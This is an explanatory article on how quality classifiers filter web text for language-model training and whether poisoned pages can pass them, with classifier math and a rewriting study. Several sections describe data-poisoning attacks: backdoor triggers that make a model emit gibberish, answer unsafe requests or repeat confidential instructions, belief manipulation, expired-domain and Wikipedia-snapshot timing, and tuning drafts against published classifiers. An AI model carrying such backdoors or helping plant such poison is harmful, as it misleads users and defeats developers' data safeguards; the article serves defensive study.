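# Quality classifiers as filters for language-model training data, and the poisoned text that can pass them

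## How web text becomes training data, and where poison enters

Developers first train large language models to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, much of which is menus, advertisements, keyword lists and copies of other pages, so developers filter it. One of their filters is the quality classifier, a small trained model that scores each document by how closely it resembles text already judged to be good, such as pages that Wikipedia cites or pages rated highly for educational value. Developers discard documents that score below a threshold. They built these classifiers to remove noise, but anyone who wants to get false or malicious text into a model's training data also has to get it past them.

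### The path of a web page

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a guide to straightening a bicycle wheel, on a page with a navigation menu above the article and a few readers' comments below it. The page can become training data only if a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. No later step can recover a page that the crawler never fetched (Paris et al., 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*). The starting pools are still enormous. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pool of 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of 245 billion raw pages, some from commercial suppliers.

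The steps that follow make up the curation pipeline. Pipelines differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026), which compares several, describes their core design as largely the same. One well-documented pipeline produced FineWeb, an open dataset that the company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to find out which steps helped (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024).

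First, a program extracts the text from the raw page by stripping away the code, the menu and other boilerplate, which leaves the article on bicycle wheels and possibly the comments. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites. Language identification then removes pages that a small classifier scores below 0.65 for English. This is a large cut for any English-only dataset. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), only 48% of the original documents remained after this step, and language identification accounted for most of the loss.

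Heuristic filters use fixed rules rather than a trained model to remove pages that look like bad text because they are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Penedo and colleagues chose three new rules by comparing a better and a worse sample of the web on more than 50 statistics. Their rules drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. In a trial, the three rules together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Because they measure only punctuation, duplication and line length, they do not remove false text that is formatted like ordinary prose.

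Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. FineWeb's version cuts every document into overlapping five-word sequences, condenses these into 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if any one group matches completely. If *s* is the share of five-word sequences that two documents have in common, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

which works out at about 5% for documents that are half alike, 77% at three quarters and nearly 100% at nine tenths. Penedo and colleagues first ran this across all 96 snapshots at once and got a surprise. In an old snapshot that they examined, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths they had thrown out, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately. A page that stays online unchanged can therefore appear in FineWeb once for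 every snapshot that contains it, and that holds for a poisoned page as well. Other developers do deduplicate across snapshots. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies alone took its pool from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Quality scoring usually comes near the end of the pipeline. Developers added it because, as *FLUX* points out, heuristic filters cannot effectively remove text that is well formed but has little content. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the classifier rates each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the threshold for keeping a page is 3. FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens after the first round of filters, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after the remaining heuristics. The quality classifier then cut it to 1.3 trillion, removing about 91% of the remaining text.

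Some developers use the score less bluntly. The Beam pipeline applies a threshold to general English and science text, drops code only if it scores low and a heuristic rule also flags it, and leaves mathematics unscored. *Olmo 3* sorts its documents by topic and quality so that the better ones can appear more than once in training, a practice known as upsampling. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes two in-house filtering models and a separate classifier for content that the developer's policies prohibit.

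*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which runs six quality classifiers over crawled pages, defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining, itself only a proxy for later benchmark results. This definition does not include accuracy. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that curation pipelines rely on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content, and that nobody had tested this assumption against fluent but deliberately wrong text before their study.

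### Poisoned documents and their aims

A poisoned document is one that someone places where a crawler may collect it, to change how a model trained on it behaves. Researchers consider attackers with rather different goals. For example, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data mixed with several kinds of poison.

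Some of the attacks use a backdoor trigger, a string that makes the poisoned model behave as the attacker intends whenever it appears in a prompt. In a denial-of-service attack, the model answers with gibberish after the trigger. Even a publisher with no malicious intent could use this attack, by putting the trigger on its own pages so that a chatbot that retrieves them produces nothing usable. In a jailbreak attack, the trigger makes the model give unsafe answers it would otherwise refuse to give. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes the model repeat its confidential instructions. Without the trigger, the model can behave normally, which makes the attack hard to find with ordinary testing.

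Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The attacker wants the model to favour a claim or product whenever the subject comes up, for instance by recommending one printer brand over another or naming the wrong river as the longer of two. Everyone who asks about the subject is exposed to the manipulation.

The last aim is to make the model worse in general. Opponents of generative AI already run tools for this purpose. One, a service called Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tracked its output and that of two programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and found some of this output in Common Crawl.

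These aims require different kinds of text. The poisoned documents for the denial-of-service attack were imitation chats in which the assistant replied with random characters. A filter would probably catch at least some such text, but a paragraph favouring a printer brand looks ordinary.

### What the attacker controls

Researchers usually assume that the attacker can write on the public web and do little else. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, consider an attacker with the same access as an ordinary web user, who leaves comments on other people's pages. This attacker does not know which pages the crawler will fetch and has no access to the training code, the data or the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues add that the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture and has no control over the order of the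 documents or over post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Even an attacker this limited can poison a dataset. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images. Wikipedia is a more relevant example for text. Its editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to enter the snapshot before editors remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote, and they warned the maintainers of all ten datasets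 they had studied.

For text on other people's pages, Graf and colleagues write the chance of ending up in the training data as a product:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

The first factor is the chance that the attacker can place text on a given page at all, which depends on the site's owner. The second is the chance that the text comes through crawling and extraction. The third is the chance that it survives the rest of the curation pipeline, including the quality classifier. An attacker has no direct control over any of the three but can make up for low chances by trying more pages. If the product of the three is *p*, getting *n* documents into the corpus takes about *n*/*p* pages. Even a small *p* may not protect a model, because about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for a backdoor, according to earlier experiments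 that Graf and colleagues cite.

Much of the research on poisoning leaves out the third factor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues added poisoned documents directly to a finished dataset, where they made up at most 0.1% of the tokens in most experiments. This is a sensible way to study what poison does once it is in the dataset, but it doesn't show whether the documents would have got in.

The attacker does have one advantage, the chance to test drafts on a classifier. Developers often keep their curation methods secret, as Penedo and colleagues note, but several have published their classifiers. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu classifier comes with a few lines of code that return a score for any text. DataComp-LM, an open project on the design of training datasets, offers its classifier for download, and NVIDIA documents another, trained on the same sample pages as Hugging Face's but with ratings from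 a different model. Graf and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can run public filtering tools while writing the text. The attacker can know the score in advance if the target developer uses a published classifier, but a public classifier is only a stand-in, and possibly a poor one, for one that the developer keeps private.

### Noise and adversaries

A page of keyword spam that scores badly on a quality classifier will keep scoring badly, because nobody is rewriting it to raise its score. For filtering purposes it is noise, however much of it there is. An adversary can check the score, revise the text and try again. The difference between noise and adversarial text also matters in training. Carlini and colleagues note that large models cope well with random errors in their training data, but that minuscule amounts of adversarial data can produce targeted mistakes.

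Test results on ordinary web pages are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will handle attacks. Hugging Face's classifier, for example, has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and false alarms) of 82% at separating pages rated 3 or higher from the rest. Its developers measured this on a sample of web pages, presumably with hardly any written to fool it.

Email filters faced the same problem twenty years ago. The first statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued that this differed from ordinary drift, in which data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, because spammers were changing their messages in response to the filter. They modelled it as a game. The filter adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total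 is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the least loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. The loss includes damage to the message, since an email altered too much no longer sells the product.

A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a more complex maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then added words typical of legitimate mail to spam that the filters had blocked. An attacker with no access to the filter needed 112 extra words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get half past maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 29 and 9, but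 finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages. The maximum entropy filter had missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary testing, but it was easier to beat once the attacker could probe it.

A published quality classifier puts an outsider in the stronger of these two positions, and because it runs on the outsider's own computer, sending it test messages involves almost no expense. The only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining on new examples of the attack, after which both filters did about as well as before. This remedy is harder to apply to training data. Email users constantly supply new examples by marking messages as spam, but nobody reads a corpus of trillions of tokens that way. Graf and colleagues observe that a developer who discovers the poison late may have to retrain the model from scratch.

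The parallel with spam gives reason for concern, but it leaves three questions about quality classifiers open. Can poisoned text score well enough to stay in the corpus, with or without an attacker who writes for the score? Does filtering increase the poison's share of the corpus, since it removes most of the ordinary text? And does the poison that passes still change the trained model, or does making it acceptable to the filter remove its effect?

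## How a classifier turns a document into a quality score

Whether poisoned text can score well depends on what the score measures. In the simplest case, a developer collects documents they consider good and a random sample of the web, then trains a small model to tell the two groups apart. Published classifiers differ mainly in where the good examples come from. Some developers use pages that people already trust, some use helpful answers to questions, and others have a large language model rate a sample of pages.

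### Trusted pages

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by how closely it resembled sources the company trusted. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain the method in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The trusted sources were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The contrasting examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

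The features are word counts. A program splits each document into words, and a hash function assigns every word to one of a fixed number of columns, so that the document becomes a list of counts. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each column. If *c*ⱼ is the count in column *j*, *w*ⱼ its weight and *b* a constant, the score is

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Words that are much more common in the reference set than in Common Crawl tend to get positive weights, and words typical of junk pages tend to get negative ones. Brown and colleagues kept documents by a random draw that favoured high scores, so a few pages unlike the reference set stayed in.

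OpenAI did not publish this classifier, but other researchers rebuilt it from the description. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a version that uses only words and short phrases as features, trained on 240 million words from trusted sources and 240 million from Common Crawl. It put 91.7% of held-out documents in the right group. The test measures whether the classifier can tell where a document came from, so a high score for an excellent Common Crawl page counts as an error.

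For its first LLaMA models, Meta used a narrower reference set, the pages that Wikipedia cites as references. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained a linear model to separate these pages from randomly sampled ones, and discarded every page it did not class as a reference. Common Crawl text that passed this filter made up 67% of the training mix. Wikipedia's editors pick these pages to support statements, so the reference set reflects at least some human judgement about reliability. However, the filter also accepts pages that no editor has judged, because they resemble the cited ones.

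### Helpful answers

*DataComp-LM* (2024) compares several kinds of filter by training language models on the text each one keeps and measuring their performance. The best filter was a classifier made with fastText, a fast open-source program for sorting text into categories. It did better than perplexity filtering, which keeps text that a language model predicts well, and a classifier that used a neural network's output as its features.

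The developers tried a reference set modelled on GPT-3's, with Wikipedia, books and an open substitute for WebText, but chose a different one. Half of it comes from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and half from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people answer questions in plain language. The classifier therefore favours web pages that read like a helpful explanation. The project's main dataset keeps the 10% of documents with the highest scores.

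FastText learns a vector, or list of numbers, for every word and every n-gram, a run of *n* adjacent words. Suppose a document contains *N* words and n-grams, and **v**ᵢ is the vector of the *i*th. FastText averages them:

**h** = (**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**_N) / *N*.

A linear layer then multiplies each entry of **h** by a weight and adds up the results, and a logistic function turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

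score = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h**)).

During training, fastText adjusts the vectors and the weights **w** together until the good examples score near 1 and the others near 0. Because both the average and the linear layer are sums, they can change places:

**w** · **h** = (**w** · **v**₁ + **w** · **v**₂ + … + **w** · **v**_N) / *N*.

Each word or n-gram therefore contributes a fixed amount, **w** · **v**ᵢ, regardless of its position or the surrounding text. The score depends only on the average of these contributions.

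This representation discards the order of sentences and paragraphs, and any relation between words too far apart to share an n-gram. For example, "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" is true and "The Rhine is longer than the Danube" is false, but they contain the same seven words. If the classifier also uses pairs of adjacent words, as the one in *The Pile* (2021) does, the sentences share five of their six pairs. Swapping the two rivers in a sentence in the middle of a 1,000-word page changes two of the page's 1,999 words and pairs, so the score will hardly change.

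### Ratings from a larger model

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a language model, Llama-3-70B, rate sample pages on the 0-to-5 scale according to written criteria. This teacher model is far too slow to rate the whole web, so Hugging Face trained a model with 110 million parameters to reproduce its ratings. The smaller model uses Arctic-Embed, a network that condenses a text into a vector, and learns to predict the teacher's rating from that vector. Its output is an estimated rating, not a probability that the page belongs to a trusted group. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) calls such a model a proxy for the teacher. With this method, what counts as good depends on the teacher's instructions.

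Arctic-Embed's embeddings depend on word order, so in principle the classifier could tell the two sentences about rivers apart. But it would learn to score them differently only if the teacher rated pages with correct facts of this kind differently from pages with incorrect ones.

*SciLitLLM* (2024) already describes this as the typical process. Its example of the small classifier is BERT, an early language model that takes little compute to run, which Meta used in 2024, the year it released Llama 3. Meta was thus no longer judging documents only by how closely they resembled the pages Wikipedia cites as references.

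The choice of teacher affects how much text the filter keeps. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compares ratings based on three teachers, from Google, Meta and Mistral. The three rank documents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but a threshold of 3 keeps the most text with Google's model and the least with Mistral's. An attacker who tests a draft on one published classifier may therefore learn roughly how other classifiers would rank it, but not whether it would pass another developer's threshold.

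A classifier copies its teacher's judgements imperfectly. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, gives an F1 score of 75% for a classifier trained on a Llama model's labels of low, medium or high quality. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a longer process for Turkish. A language model first rated about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. A fastText classifier trained on these ratings matched only 54% of the ratings for documents it had not seen. A Turkish BERT model matched 71% exactly and 94% to within one point, but it processed only about 96 documents a second, so a billion documents would take four months. The developers therefore used BERT's decisions on about 480,000 documents to train a new fastText classifier that only had to choose between keeping and discarding each document. It agreed with BERT on 94.4% of a fresh batch and ran about 90 times as fast.

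The classifier that does the filtering imitates BERT, which in turn imitates the original ratings. Its 94.4% figure measures agreement with BERT, and BERT often differed from those ratings. The final classifier also averages word vectors, so it can reproduce what BERT learned from the order of the sentences only when the vocabulary carries the same information.

### Current practice

Developers now mix these approaches. IBM built its GneissWeb dataset (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) using two fastText classifiers, one from DataComp-LM and one of its own. IBM trained its own classifier on 200,000 good documents and 200,000 bad ones. Of the good documents, 190,000 are textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model, and 10,000 are web pages that a teacher model rated at least 4 out of 5. The bad documents are pages rated 2 or less.

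Emami Gohari and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, with 6.3 trillion tokens, also went through model-based filtering. The quality classifier that NVIDIA documents follows the teacher-model design. Zyda-2 combines FineWeb-Edu and the DataComp-LM dataset with other collections and adds another round of filtering, so both datasets' classifiers affect what it contains.

*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a different way to choose the examples. The developers take a language model near the end of its training, add candidate text to the last steps, and measure how much the model improves. They then use the text that helps as the classifier's examples of good text. This method replaces a developer's opinion of good text with a measurement, but it measures only how much the text improves the model.

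The choice between classifier designs may matter less than their variety suggests. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares four classifiers by the average accuracy of models trained on the text each one selects. Models trained on a fastText classifier's selections did best, averaging 53.8%. The average was 51.4% for the DataComp-LM classifier, 51.3% for a BERT model trained on a teacher's ratings, and 49.5% for a larger neural classifier.

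### Close to the reference set, far from the web

It seems natural to read the score as a measure of resemblance to the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. Let *p*_HQ(*x*) be the probability of document *x* in the reference set, which they call high-quality, and *p*_LQ(*x*) its probability in ordinary web text. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of both and makes the best possible use of them, its score is

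*s*(*x*) = *p*_HQ(*x*) / (*p*_HQ(*x*) + *p*_LQ(*x*)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by *p*_LQ(*x*) turns this into *r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the ratio *p*_HQ(*x*) / *p*_LQ(*x*). This value increases with *r*, so the classifier ranks documents by *r*. A document can rank high because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web.

Suppose document A has a probability of 0.02 in the reference set and 0.01 on the web. Its score is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or 0.67. Document B has a probability of 0.01 in the reference set and 0.001 on the web, so its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 0.91. B ranks well above A, although A is twice as probable in the reference set.

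A developer who keeps the top-scoring share of the web keeps every document whose ratio is at least some cutoff τ. The probability of a document in the filtered corpus is then proportional to *p*_LQ(*x*) if its ratio is at least τ, and zero otherwise. The documents that pass therefore keep the relative frequencies they had on the web. Text that is common in the reference set can disappear altogether if it is also common on the web, because its ratio may fall below τ.

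To see whether real classifiers behave this way, Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models with 350 million parameters on filtered versions of RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. Their classifier was a logistic regression on the output of sBert, a small network that turns text into vectors of 384 numbers. They varied the reference set and the share of documents they kept. They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the model's loss on the reference set, which is lower when the model predicts that text better.

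Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy, except with a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest filtering lowered it again, probably because the selected text was too specialised. Loss on the reference set kept falling only when that set was ARC-Easy itself. With the others, it fell at first and then rose as the filter got stricter, whereas it should have kept falling if filtering worked by imitating the reference set. With two of these sets, OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (web text chosen for its knowledge content), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

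The team then split KnowledgePile into ten parts by the classifier's score. As filtering got stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. This is expected from the ratio, because some of the reference set looks much like ordinary web text, and a strict filter removes that kind of text from the web data.

Losing it seems to do no harm on benchmarks, and may even help. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues selected the 20% of the web that most resembled OpenOrca, which gave them a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as the reference for a second round of filtering, and a model trained on the top 1% of the result reached 53.8%. They also tested CRISP, a method that samples web text to match the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca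 as the reference, models trained on CRISP's samples predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on filtered text, but did worse on the benchmark.

The filters are useful, but they may not measure quality in general. If they did, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict lower-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a model trained on cleaner text predicts dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text itself. It mostly did when they made text dirtier on purpose by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents. When they sorted text by classifier score instead, this pattern did not appear. Training on text from the middle of the range worked better than training on either the bottom 30% or the top 5%. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject matter.

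That conclusion is partly an inference, since this test did not vary style while holding content fixed, but an accidental finding supports it. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short documents. Changing the lengths in the reference set did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also chose web examples of matching length. A classifier picks up whatever separates its two groups of examples, including features the developer never thought of as quality. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reports a more direct test, in which rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores.

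### Gains from filtering

Developers adopted these classifiers because the filtered text trains better models. Brown and colleagues report that filtering lowered GPT-3's loss on a range of text from outside its training data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the practice more systematically in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. They used the classifier Google had built for GLaM and PaLM. Removing low-scoring documents improved results on most of the question-answering tasks they tried, even though it left less training data.

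The gains also show up at larger scale. IBM's GneissWeb keeps about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and models trained on it score higher than models trained on FineWeb, by an average of 2.73 percentage points over 11 benchmarks and 1.75 points over a wider set of 20. The classifiers account for only part of this gain, because the GneissWeb recipe also removes repeated passages and text that is hard to read.

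More filtering is not always better. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on equal amounts of text that had been filtered to different degrees. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) summarise the 2021 result as evidence that aggressive filtering can hurt, perhaps because a proxy for quality becomes less reliable once developers use it to select strictly.

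Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared it with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. The computing power needed for unfiltered text to do better grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, though this is a long extrapolation from small experiments. For now, they expect filtering to stay important wherever computing power is the limiting factor.

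### Truth and intent

None of the formulas above has a term for whether a document is true or why someone wrote it. Accuracy can affect the score only through features that correlate with it, such as vocabulary typical of cranks or spammers.

In principle such traces could be enough. If the reference set contains fewer false statements than the web does, the ratio *p*_HQ / *p*_LQ is lower for a typical false statement than for a true one, and an ideal classifier that used the full text would score it lower. A real classifier has only the features. If φ(*x*) stands for the features of document *x*, the best possible score becomes

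*p*_HQ(φ(*x*)) / (*p*_HQ(φ(*x*)) + *p*_LQ(φ(*x*))),

and two documents with the same features get the same score whatever they claim. For fastText, a page that says the Danube is longer and a page that says the Rhine is longer are almost such a pair.

A large teacher model is better placed to catch factual errors, since it may well have learned which river is longer and could give a lower rating to a page that gets this wrong. But Hugging Face asked its teacher to rate educational value, and a false lesson in clear prose can look educational. The small model then has to predict that rating with far less knowledge of the world. Developers can also ask the teacher to rate pages on other criteria, as in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, where the instructions mention harmful content and sensitive personal data. This may help against openly harmful text, but probably not against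 an ordinary-looking product recommendation.

In the data they examined, Longpre and colleagues found that documents a separate classifier rated as highly toxic (insulting, obscene or threatening) had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity. This is partly because books contain both well-written prose and a good deal of profanity. Filtering for quality improved the benchmark results of models trained on the filtered data, but also made them more likely to produce toxic text.

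Experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that false text matters more than the junk that classifiers remove. The researchers added random strings of letters to their sample in some runs and web pages with shuffled words in others. This hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew, and with long enough training the larger ones benefited from most of the shuffled pages. Mohri and colleagues expect a different result for text that is wrong but otherwise looks like good data. They think a model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it.

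They did not test this, but they argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Astronomy questions averaged 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones, and in the other three subjects supporting pages were also at least ten times as common. This is reassuring about the ordinary web, at least for exam subjects, but it provides little evidence about topics on which an attacker has deliberately published false pages, especially obscure topics with few accurate pages to outweigh them.

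### Poison in the reference set

An attacker might also try to influence the examples the classifier learns from. If poisoned text got into the reference set, similar text elsewhere on the web could score higher. The length bias from OpenOrca shows how an unintended property of a reference set can carry over into the scores of a whole web dataset. But Nait Saada and colleagues planted nothing in the sets they compared, so their work does not show how much poisoned text an attack would need, or whether one would succeed.

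Outsiders can influence some reference sets more easily than others. Anyone can add a citation to Wikipedia, although an editor may remove it, and Reddit's users both write the ELI5 posts and vote on them. IBM's own classifier is harder to influence because only 5% of its good examples come from the web. IBM picked those from a random sample of 600,000 pages from all of FineWeb, so any particular page had very little chance of being included.

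## How rewriting in an encyclopedic style raises the score

Most attackers couldn't influence a classifier's reference set, but they can change the style of their own pages. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz tested how much this matters by having a language model rewrite web pages to look like Wikipedia articles and scoring every page before and after.

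### The same pages in two styles

Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrote 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in an encyclopedic style. Its instructions were to keep each page's information and approximate length and to change only the presentation. Three published classifiers then rated both versions for educational value: Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu classifier and NVIDIA's NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. The two NVIDIA classifiers are named after the teacher models whose ratings they reproduce.

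| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise | Low-scoring text that passes a threshold of 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The last column covers text that originally scored 2 or lower. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives about 7%, but the main text gives 6% and lists the figure above 7% under NemoCurator Mixtral. The preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 both contain this mismatch. The 6% figure is probably better, since it appears alongside the detailed results.

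The average page gained less than half a point and stayed far below 3, so a new style would not get most rejected pages through the filter. But few web pages pass without rewriting. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports scores for samples from every FineWeb release since 2015. On average, 8.3% of tokens scored at least 3 before 2022, and 9.7% have since. If another 6% passed, the accepted text would grow by more than half. The comparison is rough, because the 6% is a share of documents rather than tokens, and because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz do not report how many pages dropped below the threshold after rewriting.

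Raising the threshold to 4 does not remove the problem. The FineWeb-Edu classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages and did worse than the two NVIDIA classifiers at keeping them out, even though its scores rose the least on average. A small average effect can therefore hide a larger one among the high scores, which decide what a strict filter keeps.

The researchers also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas, took 20,000 from each, and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median of the originals. Subject also affected the score, and science pages were among the highest scoring. A filter with a threshold of 3 or 4 therefore favours some subjects over others, regardless of how well the pages are written.

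### What the rewriter changed

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz print three of the pages in both versions. One is a customer's chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea, whose score rose from 0.52 to 2.76. The rewritten version has a heading and calls the reviewer "a user", but it gives the same teaspoons, ounces and steeping times, and seems to teach a student nothing that the original did not. Its new score would still miss a threshold of 3, unless the developer rounded scores to the nearest whole number. The score for a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The third page, which advertises a classroom worksheet on binary code, scored 4.17 before and 4.15 after. It already read like teaching material, so it presumably had little to gain.

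The rewriter did not always follow its instructions. On the worksheet page, it added a closing sentence that recommends the resource to educators. The addition didn't raise that page's score, but similar ones may have raised other pages' scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and describe their figures as approximations.

A bigger limitation is that they tried only one kind of rewriting. Turning a blog post into an encyclopedia entry removes slang and clutter, adds headings, changes the vocabulary and replaces a person's prose with a language model's. Without a comparison, such as a plain paraphrase by the same model, we can't tell which of these changes raised the score. Formatting is probably not the whole explanation. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a model that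 correctly identified which of three filtered web datasets a text came from 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. A classifier could still distinguish text from different datasets after the researchers had rewritten it and removed its formatting. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment did not involve quality scores.

The rewriting study shows that changing a page's form, with little or no change to its information, can reverse the classifiers' decision to reject it.

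The study used ordinary web pages, so applying its result to poison is an inference. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that attackers could exploit the weakness to promote an agenda, but they did not test this. The inference seems reasonable for belief manipulation, because the rewriter had to preserve each page's claims, and a false claim about a printer can be written in encyclopedic prose as easily as a true one. It is much weaker for poison made of imitation chats full of random characters, because rewriting these as an encyclopedia entry would probably destroy the pattern the attack depends on. The 6% could understate the risk from someone who tests several drafts on a published classifier, because the experiment made only one attempt per page and never used the score to guide it.

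### The teacher's part in the bias

The three classifiers copy ratings from larger models, so they may have inherited those models' preference for certain writing styles. Hugging Face's instructions to its teacher model, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint, make this likely because they partly reward good writing. A page gets one point for each of five criteria it meets, and four of the criteria mention coherence or writing style. A page can earn the second point even if its material is disorganised and its writing incoherent, but the fourth requires a clear and consistent style, and the fifth requires writing that is easy to follow. None of the criteria mentions accuracy.

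The researchers also compared a teacher's ratings with those of three master's students from a language-processing course, who rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria. On average, the students scored the pages 0.77 points lower than the teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the model Hugging Face had used. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that much of the classifiers' trouble comes from the teacher's ratings.

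The researchers measured the gap of 0.77 on pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, sampled so that every possible teacher rating was equally common. The gap therefore doesn't estimate the teacher's error on ordinary web text. The teacher gives most ordinary pages low ratings, so people have little room to rate them lower, whereas they had much more room in this sample because fives were as common as zeros.

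A teacher can also rate pages too high without favouring a style. If Llama rated every page 0.77 points too high, the students would find exactly this gap even if Llama had no preference for Wikipedia's style. A more direct test would have the teacher and the students rate the original and rewritten versions of each page. If the teacher's ratings rose after rewriting and the students' did not, the teacher would be the likely source of the bias.

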